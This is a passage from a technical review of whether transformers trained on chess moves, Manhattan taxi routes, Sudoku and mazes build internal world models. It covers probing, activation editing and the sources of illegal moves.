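| 500,000 high-quality | 30.5% | 51.4% | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 18.1% | 12.4% | 3.4% | 18.4% |
| 16 million Lichess | 19.3% | 9.3% | 2.3% | 14.2% |

(One sentence in the paper describes these as the moves that were *illegal* on the decoded board. The table's caption gives the reading used here, which is also the only one that fits the paper's argument.)

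For the three largest collections, between 81% and 98% of the illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board. In these cases, the probe correctly decoded whatever made the move illegal, and the network predicted the move anyway. If the network followed the decoded board and went wrong only when that board was wrong, we would expect the illegal moves to be legal on the decoded board.

Without joint training, the probe for 10 million random games got 95.5% of squares right on ordinary test games, or about three wrong squares per board, and this opponent chose positions where the probe did worse. Some illegal moves will be legal on such a board by chance. Balogh and Jelasity don't compare the 14.4% with boards whose errors are scattered at random, so it's unclear whether any of it reflects the network acting on a mistaken board. The higher shares for small collections are also ambiguous,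 because their probes made more errors.

Three other results led Balogh and Jelasity to conclude that the decoded board has no causal role in most of the networks. The opponent that attacked the probe made its readings much worse, yet was often no better than a random opponent at making the network fail. This argument is weaker than it looks because games against the probe-attacking opponent were much shorter. The network in the earlier table made about three and a half times as many illegal moves per reply against that opponent as against random play. This is consistent with a link between board errors and illegal moves but doesn't establish one, because the opponent that chose unlikely moves provoked illegal moves nearly as often, so strange positions alone may have caused them.

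Second, training with a board probe hardly made the networks more robust. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the strongest opponent succeeded in 97.6% of games when training included the probe and 97.2% when it didn't. The piece letters in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* had a much larger effect when the training set was small. They raised the share of legal destinations from 74.0% to 88.4% with 15,000 games, but brought no gain with 200,000.

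With more data, networks may therefore not need help with the board. That can't be the whole explanation, because networks trained on 500,000 random games still made illegal moves almost 4% of the time, and the probe didn't help them either. The letters' place in the sequence may also matter, because the network can use them in later computation, while a probe on the last layer only requires the board to be readable there.

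The third result compares the gradients of the next-token error and the board error with respect to the last layer's activations. Each gradient gives the direction of change in the activations that most affects that error. If the two predictions relied on the same information in the same way, these directions should often be related. They were almost at right angles, with average cosine distances between 0.966 and 1, where 1 is an exact right angle.

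But the activations have 768 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space are nearly always close to perpendicular. An average near 1 can also hide positive and negative relations that cancel out. For networks trained on the next token, much of the remaining error comes from the player's choice among legal moves. Knowing the board perfectly would not remove that error, so there is little reason to expect its gradient to match the probe's. This last objection doesn't apply to the networks trained on legal distributions, whose gradients were also nearly perpendicular.

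### Where the board could still matter

All of these probes read the last layer. After that layer, a network essentially computes only a weighted sum of the activations for each possible token, and a weighted sum of the contents of the squares can't in general determine which pieces may move.

Suppose the white piece on f1 is either a bishop or a rook, and White's own pieces block every neighbouring square except one. Only the bishop can move if that square is e2, and only the rook can move if it is e1. A sum can't get all four cases right, because it would have to score the bishop higher than the rook when e2 is free and lower when e1 is free, but changing the piece changes the sum by the same amount in both cases.

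A network that computes its moves from the board must therefore combine the squares in earlier layers. By the last layer it needs only the result. The board may still be readable there as a leftover, but the final step not using it is little evidence about whether earlier layers did. *MetaOthello* similarly points out that an edit made after the last layer can remap the output but can't redirect the computation already done.

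Karvonen's results are consistent with this. He repeated the removal of a piece in his 8-layer network, but edited only one layer at a time.

| Layer edited | Moves legal with the piece removed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% |
| 3 | 47.6% |
| 4 | 73.4% |
| 5 | 85.5% |
| 6 | 77.2% |
| 7 | 56.8% |
| 8 | 42.5% |

Without an edit, the figure is 41.0%. An experimenter who tried only the last layer would have found almost no effect and might have concluded that the network didn't use the board. The same edit in the fifth layer more than doubled the share of legal moves. (The first two layers do worse than no edit, probably because the board isn't yet in the form that the edit assumes and the edit disrupts other information.)

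This shows that Balogh and Jelasity's evidence can't rule out that the 24 networks use their boards. It doesn't show that they do, because the 24 networks had a different design and notation, and most trained on different games. Balogh and Jelasity established only that the board readable from the last layer neither determines the move nor prevents illegal ones.

The probes also read the board one token too early for many of the errors. A move consists of a starting square and an ending square, and the probes read the activations just after the previous move, when the network chooses the starting square. The network chooses the ending square one token later, from activations the probes did not read. If the board represented in those later activations was wrong, the network could choose an illegal ending square even though the earlier reading was right.

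A network might also have the right board but apply the rules badly, just as a beginner can see every piece correctly and still leave the king in check. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the illegal moves by type, and the most common types included moving a piece that was blocked or had to deal with a check. Another common group included jumping over pieces, invalid castling and moving next to the enemy king. They note that only attempts to move from an empty square, or to move the opponent's piece, clearly point to a wrong board. The common errors resemble those that remained in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* after more training, which mostly involved blocked paths and checks.

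On this account, the illegal moves come from a defect in how the networks get from a position to a move. The networks would still be unsound, but the board would play some part in their choice of moves. Probing every layer at both squares of the move would help decide between the explanations. So would correcting the board in the middle layers just before an illegal move and checking whether the move becomes legal.

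### Networks trained to output the board

All the networks discussed so far learned mainly or only from moves, so an illegal move might also mean that they never learned to follow the position well. Walker and Lyons trained the networks in their Chess-World-Model benchmark directly to follow the position, using 10 million human games.

They compared a transformer with three kinds of recurrent network, which carry a state of fixed size through the game and update it at each move. The table gives the share of positions that the largest version of each network (35 to 43 million weights) got entirely right. The last column counts only the 64 squares.

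| Network | Human games | Random games, same lengths | Full random games | Full random games, squares only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.25% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.97% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.08% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.44% |

A modest network can thus compute the board almost perfectly from the moves of a human game. Ignoring the counters, about 22.5% of the human test positions also occurred in training, but accuracy on the rest was still at least 99.93%, so memorised positions don't explain the result. Recurrent networks did much better than the transformer at smaller sizes. With about 8 million weights, Mamba-3 got 98.13% of human positions right, while the transformer got 74.44%.

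Random games of the same length were harder, although every move in them also occurred somewhere in training. Scores fell further on the full random games, which averaged 328 moves compared with 69 for the human games, but some of that drop has little to do with the board. Gated DeltaNet got both move counters right in only 65.92% of positions, which is why its exact score is so much lower than its score for the squares.

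Networks that learned from human games were less reliable in unfamiliar positions, even with direct training on the board. The same may have happened to Balogh and Jelasity's Lichess networks after random openings. These networks could have made illegal moves because their middle layers represented the board incorrectly, because they misapplied a rule to a correct board, or because they chose moves without using the board. The study's last-layer probes can't show which of these happened.

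General-purpose language models show a similar division between simple and complex errors when they comment on chess games. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) reports that open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or suggest illegal continuations. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 largely avoided mistakes about the current position, but without tools, the variations they gave became inconsistent after several moves. Tools for checking the board and the legality of moves removed most basic errors and left mainly tactical ones, such as overlooking a defence.

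## Manhattan taxi routes: incoherent outputs and a faithful internal map

Two groups have studied the same transformer, trained on random routes through Manhattan, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues judged this network and two similar ones by the routes they produced and concluded that all three were "very far from recovering the true street map". In 2026, Beckmann and colleagues examined the network's activations and found an accurate map that it uses to choose its turns. They also traced most of its illegal turns to a specific fault, which nobody has yet done for the chess networks.

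### Routes as lists of turns

The world is a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A street is a link in one direction, so a two-way block counts twice. Each street has one of eight compass labels, and no intersection has two exits with the same label. A training route consists of the starting intersection, the destination, the label of each street taken (N, NW, E and so on) and an end marker. The network learns to predict the next token. Only the first two tokens identify intersections, so the network has to infer the taxi's current position.

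The world state is the taxi's current intersection and its destination. The taxi could be at any intersection, so a decoded position can be wrong but never illegal. Consistency therefore depends on whether the decoded position after each turn is the intersection that the street leads to.

Vafa and colleagues built three training sets:

- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between the pickup and drop-off points of a real taxi ride from early 2014.
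- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes between such points, each the shortest on one of 50 versions of the map with random delays added to the streets.
- **Random walks:** 91 million routes of 3 to 100 random legal turns. The destination is wherever the walk happened to end.

The network for shortest paths had 89 million weights and the other two had 1.5 billion. All three navigated well between pairs of intersections that were not in the training data. Of the routes from the shortest-path network, 97% were the true shortest path.

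The table gives the results for each training set. In the detour tests, the experimenters replaced some of the network's turns with other legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. Random detours were arbitrary legal turns, and adversarial detours were the legal turns the network rated least likely.

| Test | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
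| Most probable turn is legal | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Linear probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% random detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% random detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
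| Valid routes, 75% random detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Valid routes, 75% adversarial detours | 0% | 0% | 51% |

A single detour was usually enough to make the shortest-path network fail. When each turn had a 1% chance of a detour, about a third of its routes failed. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, and at that rate about a third of routes that long would contain at least one detour.

The random-walk network was far more robust than the shortest-path network, but press coverage tended to omit this difference. In PC Gamer's *New MIT study shows what you already knew about AI*, Vafa describes accuracy falling from nearly 100% to 67% when 1% of streets close. That matches the shortest-path network's accuracy when 1% of its turns were replaced. The random-walk network stayed at 99% or better under the same change.

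The low compression and distinction scores of the first two networks also need careful interpretation, because the histories in those tests are random walks, which are very different from shortest paths. A network could represent the map correctly and still fail when the taxi has spent 40 turns going in circles.

That explanation doesn't apply to the random-walk network, which still failed half of the compression tests. But its score depends heavily on the minimum probability at which a turn counts as accepted. When the threshold was lowered from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, its compression precision rose to 0.79, while distinction precision stayed at 1.00 and distinction recall at 0.97. Vafa and colleagues regard their conclusion as stable across thresholds, which is true for the other two networks, but this one does noticeably better at the lower threshold. At 1 in a million, its compression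 precision reached 0.99, but only because nearly every turn then counted as accepted, and distinction recall fell to 0.11.

### Drawing a map from the routes

To show what the scores meant, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by each network's routes. They sampled 6,400 pairs of intersections, let the network produce a route for each, and fitted streets to the routes:

1. Start with the real intersections in their real places and no streets.
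2. Follow each route turn by turn, adding the real street wherever there is one.
3. If a turn matches no real street, add a false one. Of the intersections within half a mile, choose the one from which the most later turns make sense.
4. Drop the route if an intersection would need more than four exits.

The method is lenient toward the network, but the random-walk network's map still had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. The procedure also failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa says he gets completely different maps of Manhattan depending on whether he turns right or left.

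The control described earlier, which added errors to correct routes, gave a map much closer to the real one, but it leaves out one important kind of error. Each added error changed the label of a single turn and left the rest of the route unchanged, so the algorithm can usually repair the damage with a false street to the nearby intersection that the taxi really reached next. A network that had a good map but lost track of the taxi's position would produce later turns that suit some other intersection. The algorithm would then look for a false street to a place where those turns fit, which could easily produce a flyover.

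A small number of errors is also enough to spoil such a map. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk network made an illegal turn in 8.5% of these routes. That is about 540 illegal turns in 6,400 routes, and each may add a false street to a map with fewer than 10,000 real ones.

### Finding the intersections inside the network

Beckmann and colleagues decoded the taxi's position using averages. For each intersection, they averaged the network's activations over the moments in training rides when the taxi was there, then subtracted the overall average to get a vector for that intersection. To decode a position in a new ride, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations. This method is so simple that the decoder is unlikely to be computing the position itself.

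At the 18th of 48 layers, it found the right intersection in 99.7% of about 202,000 positions, compared with 98.1% for a trained linear probe. It decoded 99.6% of the 4,497 intersections in the test rides with at least 90% accuracy, and the lowest accuracy for any intersection was 78%.

The experimenters then changed the taxi's encoded position to see whether the network used it. Suppose two intersections, X and T, are each one turn from the destination but in different directions. After the taxi drives to X, the experimenters subtract X's vector from the activations at the 11th layer and add T's. If the network relies on this position, it should now predict the turn that leads from T to the destination.

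In 200 test cases, it did so 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the experimenters used vectors for random intersections and never without an edit. Across all the cases they could construct, the edit worked more than half the time for 94.0% of intersections and at least once for 99.3%. This is strong evidence that the network uses the position, because the edit doesn't specify a turn.

The vectors also encode which turns are legal at each intersection. Beckmann and colleagues took each intersection's average activations at layer 31 and passed them through the network's output step, as though they came from the last layer. Counting every direction with a probability above 1% as legal gave exactly the right set of turns for 99.4% of intersections.

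But a map must also show where the exits lead. To test for this, they trained eight linear probes, one per direction, to predict the vector of the next intersection from the activations during a ride. They trained the probes on three quarters of the intersections and tested them on the rest, including on turns the taxi did not take. The probes identified the correct next intersection in 89.2% of cases.

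A second test used no trained probe. The experimenters put an intersection's vector into an otherwise averaged context, fed the network a turn, and checked which intersections' vectors grew most. The correct intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%.

These are the weakest results for the map, and they concern the part that matters most for transition consistency. However, much of the shortfall probably comes from the tests. A network that was wrong about one street in nine would soon lose track of its position, but the decoded position was right 99.7% of the time in rides that averaged about 50 turns.

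The network also seems to track its position by building on earlier estimates. Beckmann and colleagues erased the position information that the latest token could retrieve from earlier ones. In rides of 27 to 34 turns, this lowered decoding accuracy from 99.8% to 14.8%. When they left the last six positions intact, accuracy was 91.7%. Erasing the information about past turns instead barely lowered accuracy, to 99.0%.

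This is closer to move-by-move updating than anything found in Othello-GPT. The model can't update strictly one turn at a time, though, because a position read at layer 18 can result from at most 18 successive updates, and these rides have more turns than that. The early layers must compute at least a rough estimate in some other way.

### The goal compass

The network needs more than the legal turns to reach a destination. It also represents the direction of the destination, in what Beckmann and colleagues call its goal compass.

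They found it by sorting ride positions into 16 groups according to the bearing of the destination. They removed each intersection's own average, so that the groups would differ in bearing and not in location, and then averaged the activations in each group. If μ_b is the average for group b and θ_b its bearing, two sums give the axes of a plane:

v_cos = Σ cos(θ_b) μ_b

v_sin = Σ sin(θ_b) μ_b

The decoded bearing is the angle of the current activations within this plane, with both axes scaled to length one. On new rides, its median error at layer 16 was 18.1°.

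The experimenters could also steer the taxi by setting the compass to a chosen bearing at every turn. The taxi travelled in that direction over the next 12 turns, again with a median error of 18.1°. When they removed the compass, the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 turns away fell from 94% to 23%, although more than 99% of turns remained legal. A test that only checks whether turns are legal would therefore have missed the loss of the compass.

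The intersection vector mostly determines which turns are possible, and the compass mostly determines which of those turns the network is more likely to take. The compass gives a bearing rather than a route. The network's routes also wander because it learned from random walks, and in one test they averaged 3.7 times the shortest distance. The wandering is partly a learned tendency, since pushing the activations along a single direction cut the average to 1.26 times the shortest distance, though slightly fewer rides ended at the destination.

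### How the network loses its place

A network with this map still makes illegal turns. Beckmann and colleagues attribute nearly all of them to errors in the network's representation of its current position, and the explanation begins with how the intersections share space in the activations.

The activations at each layer have 1,600 dimensions, so at most 1,600 vectors can all be at right angles to one another. The network represents more than 4,500 intersections, and most of the variation among their vectors lies in 244 dimensions. The vectors therefore overlap, an arrangement known as superposition. The average angle between an intersection's vector and its nearest neighbour is 48°, so when the network represents one intersection, it also partly activates others.

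This does no harm as long as the signal for the true position is strong. Let w be the strength of that signal, θ the angle between the true intersection's vector and a wrong one, and e the amount of unrelated activity that happens to point towards the wrong one. The wrong intersection then scores higher than the true one if

e > w(1 − cos θ)

A slip can thus happen because w is small, e is large, or the two vectors are close together. A weak signal also allows slips to intersections whose vectors are further away.

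The signal gets weak in situations that training rarely covered. A random walk's destination is wherever the walk stops, so late in a walk the destination is usually near. But the routes used to reconstruct the map had endpoints a median of 32 turns apart, compared with 9 in training, and the network wandered, so it was often still far from the destination after many turns.

Points at least 60 turns into a ride and at least 20 turns from the destination make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of these harder ones, but they account for 57.4% of the illegal turns. At these points, the position signal drops sharply, and unrelated activity grows with the length of the ride.

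Replacing a nearby destination with a distant one, while keeping the same start and turns, weakened the signal in 86.5% of 800 cases. The network seems to have learned this adjustment, but its purpose is unclear.

In the last step, a wrong or blurred position makes illegal turns probable. The table groups the illegal turns by what the activations contained just before each one. The last column shows how much of the probability of an illegal turn disappeared when the experimenters kept the true position signal and removed everything else in the 244 dimensions.

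| Position just before the illegal turn | Share of illegal turns | Illegal probability removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong intersection with an overlapping vector is strongest | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is strongest, but others are also active | 24% | 90% |
| A wrong intersection with little overlap is strongest | 29% | 63% |
| A signal to give up and stop is active, and the position is noisy | 16% | 74% |

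Most of the remaining 6% were turns to which the network gave almost no probability, but which came up in random sampling.

The second row is interesting in light of the chess results, where most illegal moves were also illegal on the decoded board. Here too, the decoded position was right and the turn was wrong, because the decoder reports only the strongest intersection while weaker ones also influence the output. Whether something similar happens in chess networks is an open question. (The criterion for this row is rather loose, since it only requires the illegal turn to be legal at one of the dozen or so most active wrong intersections. The result of clearing them away is better evidence.)

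Beckmann and colleagues also produced the fault on purpose. In 400 cases where the position was clear, they added the vector for a wrong intersection to the activations. With the strongest edit, the network's top choice became illegal in 48% of cases, and every one of those choices was legal at the wrong intersection. Random edits of the same size made the top choice illegal in 12% of cases.

### Why most slips do no harm

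In ordinary operation, most slips to a wrong intersection don't cause an illegal turn. Intersections with the closest vectors tend to have the same legal turns, so the network can confuse them and still output a legal turn.

The map has 104 different sets of legal turns. For 91% of intersections, the vector is closer to the average for its own set than to the average for any other. That figure is somewhat inflated because each average includes the intersection's own vector. By a stricter measure, 61% of intersections have the same legal turns as the intersection with the nearest vector. Intersections near each other in Manhattan also have somewhat similar vectors, but groups formed from the vectors match legal turns much better than they match location.

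The wrong intersection typically allows all the same turns as the true one in a harmless slip, but only a third of them in the slips that produced the first row of the table. After a harmless slip, the memory of recent positions often corrects the network. In the harder rides, the network ranked the wrong intersection highest at 1.5% of steps and recovered within five turns in about two-thirds of those cases.

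The grouping appears early in training. Beckmann and colleagues retrained a smaller network on random walks and tested it during training. After 1% of the training, its intersection vectors already gave the exact set of legal turns in 98% of cases, but it decoded only 22% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. By the end, that share had reached 99.6% and the grouping was largely intact. The network apparently learned to distinguish kinds of intersections before it learned to identify individual ones.

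Vafa, Chang and colleagues took a similar tendency in Othello networks as a sign that the networks rely on legal moves more than on the board. In the taxi network, the grouping occurs even though individual intersections can be identified almost perfectly, so the grouping alone does not show that the finer distinctions are missing.

### Two histories, one intersection

The compression test seemed to provide the most direct evidence of an incoherent map. If the network accepts different continuations after two routes to the same intersection, the natural explanation is that it represents the routes as ending at different intersections.

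Beckmann and colleagues checked this in 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In all 146 pairs, both routes decoded to the correct intersection. The network represented the taxi's location correctly even in the pairs that failed, and its errors arose later in the continuation.

To confirm this, they kept 60 pairs of routes fixed and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.98 for destinations 1 to 4 turns away, 0.70 at 31 to 45 turns, and 0.17 at 61 to 99 turns. Illegal turns rose from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand. Both routes decoded correctly in 419 of the 420 combinations. An incoherent representation of the starting point should have lowered the score for nearby destinations too.

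The test is also very strict over long distances. For the most distant destinations, the 30 continuations had about 85 turns each, or 2,550 in total, and a single rejection means failure. If disagreements were independent, two histories that disagreed on one turn in 3,700 would fail half the time. One illegal turn in a continuation will often cause a failure, since the network would have to accept the same illegal turn after the other history to pass.

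A high score can also be misleading. Very early in training, the smaller network had a compression score of 0.40, although fewer than 2% of its rides stayed on the map, because the two histories being compared led to the same wrong continuations.

The 146 pairs are limited evidence because decoding the nearest intersection ignores how strong the signal is and what else is active. Two histories can decode to the same intersection but differ in both respects. The compression test detects the consequences of such differences, and its result is still valid as a description of the network's outputs.

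If a weak position signal is the problem, strengthening it should help. Beckmann and colleagues therefore repeated all three tests, adding the vector of the true intersection at layer 11 after every turn.

| Test | Without help | With the position strengthened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% |
| Rides that succeed with 75% adversarial detours | 63.1% | 71.9% |
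| Compression precision | 0.524 | 0.691 |

(The 63.1% compares with 51% in the original study, which had a standard error of five percentage points.)

The edit removed about two-thirds of the rides with illegal turns, but only about a third of the compression failures and a quarter of the detour failures. Even with the correct position supplied from outside at every turn, the network failed nearly a third of the compression tests and more than a quarter of the detour rides. Some of these failures are to be expected. In a separate run of 10,000 detour rides, 10.7% ended with the network stopping in the wrong place, which is a different error from an illegal turn. A stronger edit, or one at several layers, might also have prevented more failures.

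Slips don't seem to fully explain the compression score. Beckmann and colleagues tested two smaller random-walk networks, which had the wrong intersection on top a third and a sixth as often as the large one. If the score mainly reflected such slips, the smaller networks should have scored much higher, but they scored 0.523 and 0.556, compared with 0.524 for the large network.

These smaller networks come from *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025), which reports higher compression scores for them, 0.65 and 0.71, using destinations no more than 50 turns away. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues chose that limit so that failures of long-range planning would not look like faults in the map. Beckmann and colleagues got lower scores from the original test, which allows longer distances. This suggests that the limit made a considerable difference.

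The 2024 verdict by Vafa and colleagues is partly right. They defined recovering the world as accepting exactly the legal continuations after every history, and the random-walk network does not do that. It also navigates unreliably over long distances. But it has an accurate internal map and uses it, so they were wrong to conclude that the map is incoherent. Their reconstructed map showed the network's errors in tracking its position as if they were streets.

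### Shortest paths leave a much weaker map

Beckmann and colleagues ran the same tests on all three original networks. The original conclusion holds up much better for networks trained on shortest paths.

| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intersections decoded with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where moving the position works in most cases | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
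| Next intersection correct, held-out intersections | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Exact set of legal turns | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
| Typical error when steering by the goal compass | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Hard rides without an illegal turn | 71.7% | 74.7% | 91.5% |

The 12.7% figure seems to conflict with the 91% accuracy that Vafa and colleagues got from a probe on the same network, but the difference comes mainly from the decoder. A probe that Beckmann and colleagues trained on the shortest-path network found the right intersection 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the averages. But when they used the probe's vectors to move the taxi's encoded position, the network made the intended turn in only 20.5% of cases, compared with 35.5% for the averages and 2.5% without an edit. The network's activations do contain the taxi's position, but much less of that information is in a form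 known to affect the next turn.

Only the goal compass works nearly as well here as in the random-walk network. This makes sense for a network trained only on efficient routes, because heading towards the destination is often enough to choose the next turn, and the training data never included the consequences of a wrong one.

The amount of training doesn't explain the gap. The noisy-shortest-path network was as large as the random-walk network and processed more training data, about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion, because it went through its routes five times. Yet its map was about as poor as that of the much smaller shortest-path network. The random walks added variety, since they reach each intersection from every direction and leave it by every exit.

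Changing what the network has to predict seems to matter less. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) retrained networks on the shortest-path routes with extra objectives, such as predicting the next eight turns at once. The best version raised the accuracy of a linear position probe from 92.6% to 96.7% and the similarity between activations for different routes to the same state from 0.69 to 0.85. But the outputs remained nearly as inconsistent as before. Compression precision rose only from 0.108 to 0.143, and distinction precision fell from 0.357 to 0.285. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes rose from 69% to 73%.

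*Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast on small grids. Every grid had 16 places with new random names, so a network had to work out the layout from the route in its prompt. One network learned to continue random walks, and another learned to give the shortest path between two places after seeing a route that visited all 16.

A linear probe could read a place's coordinates from the random-walk network by the eighth layer. Erasing the activations for all past directions from that layer on did not harm the network's ability to complete a loop, so it no longer needed them. The shortest-path network kept depending on past directions through all 12 layers. On larger grids, the random-walk network still predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly, while the shortest-path network failed most new tasks.

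The random-walk network did not always use its map. After two or three steps, it tended to predict a return to the previous place, which is always legal. Its accuracy fell to 71% around 11 steps, as it relied less on this rule, and was above 96% beyond 30 steps. In its last layers, it grouped places by available moves, with separate clusters for corners and edges and one for the middle, much as the taxi network groups intersections.

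The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training routes, because the two networks also had different tasks. But when Baumgartner and colleagues trained the shortest-path network further on prompts containing random walks, it performed better on new grids but still relied on the list of directions in every layer, which suggests that early training can have a lasting effect.

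## Sudoku and mazes: whether the constraints themselves are represented

A decoded taxi position can't break a rule, but the whole task in Sudoku is to satisfy rules. The player fills a 9×9 grid so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A network that solves these puzzles could represent the contents of each cell and apply the rules afterwards. It could also directly represent the facts the rules depend on, such as which digits a row already contains.

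### Rows, columns and boxes instead of cells

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. Each token places one digit in one cell. A sequence lists the clues, then a marker, then the solver's placements, including wrong guesses it later undoes. On new puzzles, the network got 97.5% of grids entirely right.

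The table shows how well three sets of linear probes did on the activations at the marker.

| What the probes predict | Number of probes | Best accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which digit is in a cell | 81 | about 80% |
| Whether a digit is still possible in a cell | 729 | 100%, with all nine digits of a cell right at once |
| Whether a digit is already in a row, column or box | 243 | 100%, with all 27 groups right at once for a digit |

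*Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) had already found information about possible digits in a similar network. Kniazev and Fijalkow's probe vectors suggest that such information comes from the cell's row, column and box. For the same digit, the vectors for two cells have a cosine similarity of about 0 if the cells share no row, column or box, 0.33 if they share one, and 0.65 if they share two. These values are close to the 0, 1/3 and 2/3 that would result if each vector were the sum of three unrelated vectors of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box.

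Two grids that differ only in their top two rows show what such a code leaves out.

| | Grid A | Grid B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | 5 · · 3 · · · · · | 3 · · 5 · · · · · |
| Row 2 | 3 · · 5 · · · · · | 5 · · 3 · · · · · |

Nine perfect cell probes would read a 5 in the first cell of row 1 and a 3 in the fourth in grid A, and the reverse in grid B. The row code has nine yes-or-no answers, one per digit, and for row 1 the answers for 3 and 5 are "yes" in both grids. The columns would often distinguish the grids, but here columns 1 and 4 each contain a 3 and a 5 in both grids, and so do the two boxes. All 243 answers are therefore the same, and a cell probe given only these answers would have to be wrong about one of the grids.

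The network loses nothing it needs to solve the puzzle, because every empty cell has the same possible digits in both grids. The two grids allow the same continuations, so they would count as one state in the sequence compression test.

A linear probe can easily work out the possible digits from this code. Let R, C and B be 1 if digit d is already in the cell's row, column and box, and 0 if not. For an empty cell:

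d is possible if and only if R + C + B = 0

The reverse inference is unreliable. If d is in the cell, all three numbers are 1, but they can also all be 1 when the cell is empty and d appears elsewhere in its row, column and box. Kniazev and Fijalkow explain the weak cell probes this way, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their cell probes output one of nine digits and have no option for "empty". Filled cells can be ambiguous too. In the example, both 3 and 5 are present in the row, column and box of all four filled cells. In such cases a probe would be right often but not always, which fits an accuracy of 80%.

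### Whether decoded grids repeat a digit

Kniazev and Fijalkow don't report checking decoded grids for repeated digits. Grids assembled from the cell probes would probably often fail such a check. With 25 clues read at 80% accuracy, only about 0.4% of grids would have every clue right if errors were independent. But the check would be a poor measure of the network, since the network doesn't seem to store the grid cell by cell.

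The row, column and box code can't represent a repeated digit, because "row 1 contains a 5" is true whether the row has one 5 or two. A better check for this code would count the rows, columns and boxes that contain each digit. In a legal grid, the three counts must be equal because no two copies of a digit share a row, column or box. The decoded answers at the marker are all correct, so they pass this check automatically. The check would be more informative after an edit to the activations, when the decoded state no longer has to match a real grid.

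In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) came closer to testing whether a network represents repeated digits. They studied a small network that outputs a whole grid at once and revises it over up to 16 rounds. Its grids often break the rules, so they could label each cell by whether its digit occurs more than once in its row, column or box. In the last round, linear probes predicted these labels with about 88% accuracy. Removing the probes' directions from the activations harmed the solutions no more than removing random directions did.

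Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network doesn't rely on these directions. But the probes may not have found much to remove. Another of their probes was 82.5% accurate at predicting whether a cell was correct, when about 82% of cells were correct. In a version of the network trained on mazes, a probe for whether the path was valid was 95.7% accurate, when about 92% of paths were valid. The 88% should likewise be compared with the share of cells that contain no repeat.

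A larger edit to the Sudoku network, replacing its main internal state in the last round with the state from another puzzle, lowered accuracy by 67 percentage points. It also moved the output towards the other puzzle, even in some cells that the clues had already fixed. The state clearly carries a solution, but it is not yet known whether it also carries a record of broken rules that the network uses.

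### From excluded digits to a placement

Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether their transformer uses its code by editing the activations in 300 puzzles just before the network filled a cell. The edit marked the chosen digit as already present in the cell's row, column and box. The score for that placement averaged 17 logits before the edit and fell by up to 25 on average. The network's top choice changed in 99% of cases.

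The 99% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same kind of edit at the earliest point tested changed the top choice almost as often, even though the code is stable only from the fourth layer onward. The experiment also had no comparison with random edits. In the layers where the edit worked best, about a quarter of the new top choices were illegal even on the original grid, so the edit probably disturbed other information too.

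Some attention heads in the middle layers attend mostly to one box or to three neighbouring rows or columns, and lower the scores of digits already present there. Kniazev and Fijalkow replaced the output of each of three such heads with its average. The logits of illegal placements in each head's region rose by 0.9 to 1.7, while those in a comparable region fell slightly, so each head helps enforce the rules in one part of the grid.

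In the last layer, 91 neurons respond when exactly one digit remains possible in a particular cell. Every cell has one or two of them. They raise the scores of all nine digits in their cell by about 3 logits each, and the right digit is already ahead of the other eight in 98.8% of cases, so they mainly affect which cell the network fills next. When Kniazev and Fijalkow switched off the neurons for one cell with a single possible digit, the probability of the correct placement there fell by 59 percentage points, while the score for another such cell barely changed.

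### Reading the walls of a maze

In a maze, the walls are the constraints. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers on mazes written as text. Each text contains a shuffled list of connections between neighbouring cells, a start, a target and the shortest path. They then trained linear probes to decode every wall from the activations at a single token, the marker just before the path.

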